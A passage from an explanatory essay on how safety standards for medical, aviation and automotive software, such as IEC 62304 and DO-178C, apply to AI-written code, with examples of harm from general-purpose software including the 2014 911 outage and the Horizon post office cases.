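The main standard for medical device software today, IEC 62304, does not take such estimates into account. It sorts software into classes A, B and C by how badly a failure could hurt someone, as *Vibe Medicine* (2026) explains. Class C software could contribute to death or serious injury, Class B software could contribute only to lesser injuries, and Class A software poses no unacceptable risk. When choosing the class, engineers must assume that the software will fail. They can't justify a lower class by saying that a bug would be rare, but they can if something outside the software, such as a physical limit on the dose, would protect the patient.

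Class A software needs written requirements, system tests and a process for handling problems. Class B also needs a documented structure and checks on individual units of code, and Class C adds a detailed design for each unit. The standard doesn't set a maximum failure rate for the software.

Manufacturers may still release medical software with known bugs. IEC 62304 requires them to record the remaining bugs and, for software in safety classes B and C, to judge whether any creates an unacceptable risk. In its 2023 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies applying to sell a device to list the software's unresolved bugs. Engineers still decide which bugs to fix, but they have to explain their decisions to an outsider.

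The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation*, from 2002, recommends that someone other than the programmer check the work. Software failures led to 242 of the 3,140 device recalls the FDA analysed from 1992 to 1998. In 192 of these, the manufacturer had introduced the bug while changing the software after its first release. Even if AI tools make software easier to change, each change will still need an independent check.

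### How these industries treat AI-written code

In 2025 and 2026, regulators published much more about AI inside products than about AI that writes the products' code. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers devices that contain AI models. The European aviation regulator's proposal of November 2025 covers AI systems that aircraft or aviation staff use. Neither seems to create separate rules for ordinary code that an AI tool wrote, so the existing standards apply to it.

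In aviation, the companion standard DO-330 explains when a tool itself needs approval. If engineers want to skip checking a tool's output, they must first show that the tool is reliable enough. This would be very hard for a language model, which may answer the same request differently each time. Engineers can still use one to draft code, provided they check the draft as thoroughly as they would a person's. This saves less work than it would in ordinary software. If writing code is 20% of the work on a project, an AI tool that did it instantly would cut the total by only 20%, unless it also helped with the checking.

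*Generation and Verification* (2026) describes an AI assistant used on live projects at AUMOVIO, a maker of car electronics and other parts. Engineers there must review code, trace it to a requirement and check it before adding it to the project. In the trial, they used the tool's checking function more than any other, often on existing code. They didn't fully trust the AI's output, even though it scored well. The trial was small and measured how engineers used the tool, not how many bugs reached cars.

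*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) proposes adjusting human oversight to the regulatory consequences of each task. The proposal resembles aviation's existing system of levels, but a company would have to classify each task correctly before the agent started.

Independent checking could weaken without anyone breaking a rule. DO-178C allows tools to do some of the independent checking, but it long predates coding agents. Because AI reviewers often miss the same bugs, regulators should not treat a second session with the same model as equivalent to a second engineer.

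### Ordinary software that people's safety depends on

These safety rules usually depend on what a manufacturer intends its product to do, but people often rely on ordinary software in emergencies. In April 2014, a program that routed 911 calls in the United States stopped working properly because a counter had reached its preset limit of 40 million. More than 6,600 calls failed in seven states over about six hours. The program had no aviation safety level or medical safety class, although a failed emergency call can easily lead to a death.

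Hospitals depend on general-purpose software too. During the CrowdStrike outage, Jeffrey Tully and colleagues (2025) detected disrupted services at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they could observe. Staff use some of those services directly in caring for patients, though the researchers could not tell whether anyone was harmed. Since 2016, US law has excluded many electronic health record systems from the definition of a medical device, so the FDA's rules for device software don't apply to them.

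Software can ruin lives without physically injuring anyone. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, in cases that relied on Horizon, an accounting system with bugs that could make money appear missing. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the defendants had little access to the records that might have provided it.

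The EU's directive could help some people who are physically harmed by general-purpose software. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, so a company that knows hospitals rely on its service may not be able to avoid liability by calling it an office tool. But a claim comes only after someone has been hurt, and the directive doesn't require the company to trace its requirements or have its code independently checked beforehand.
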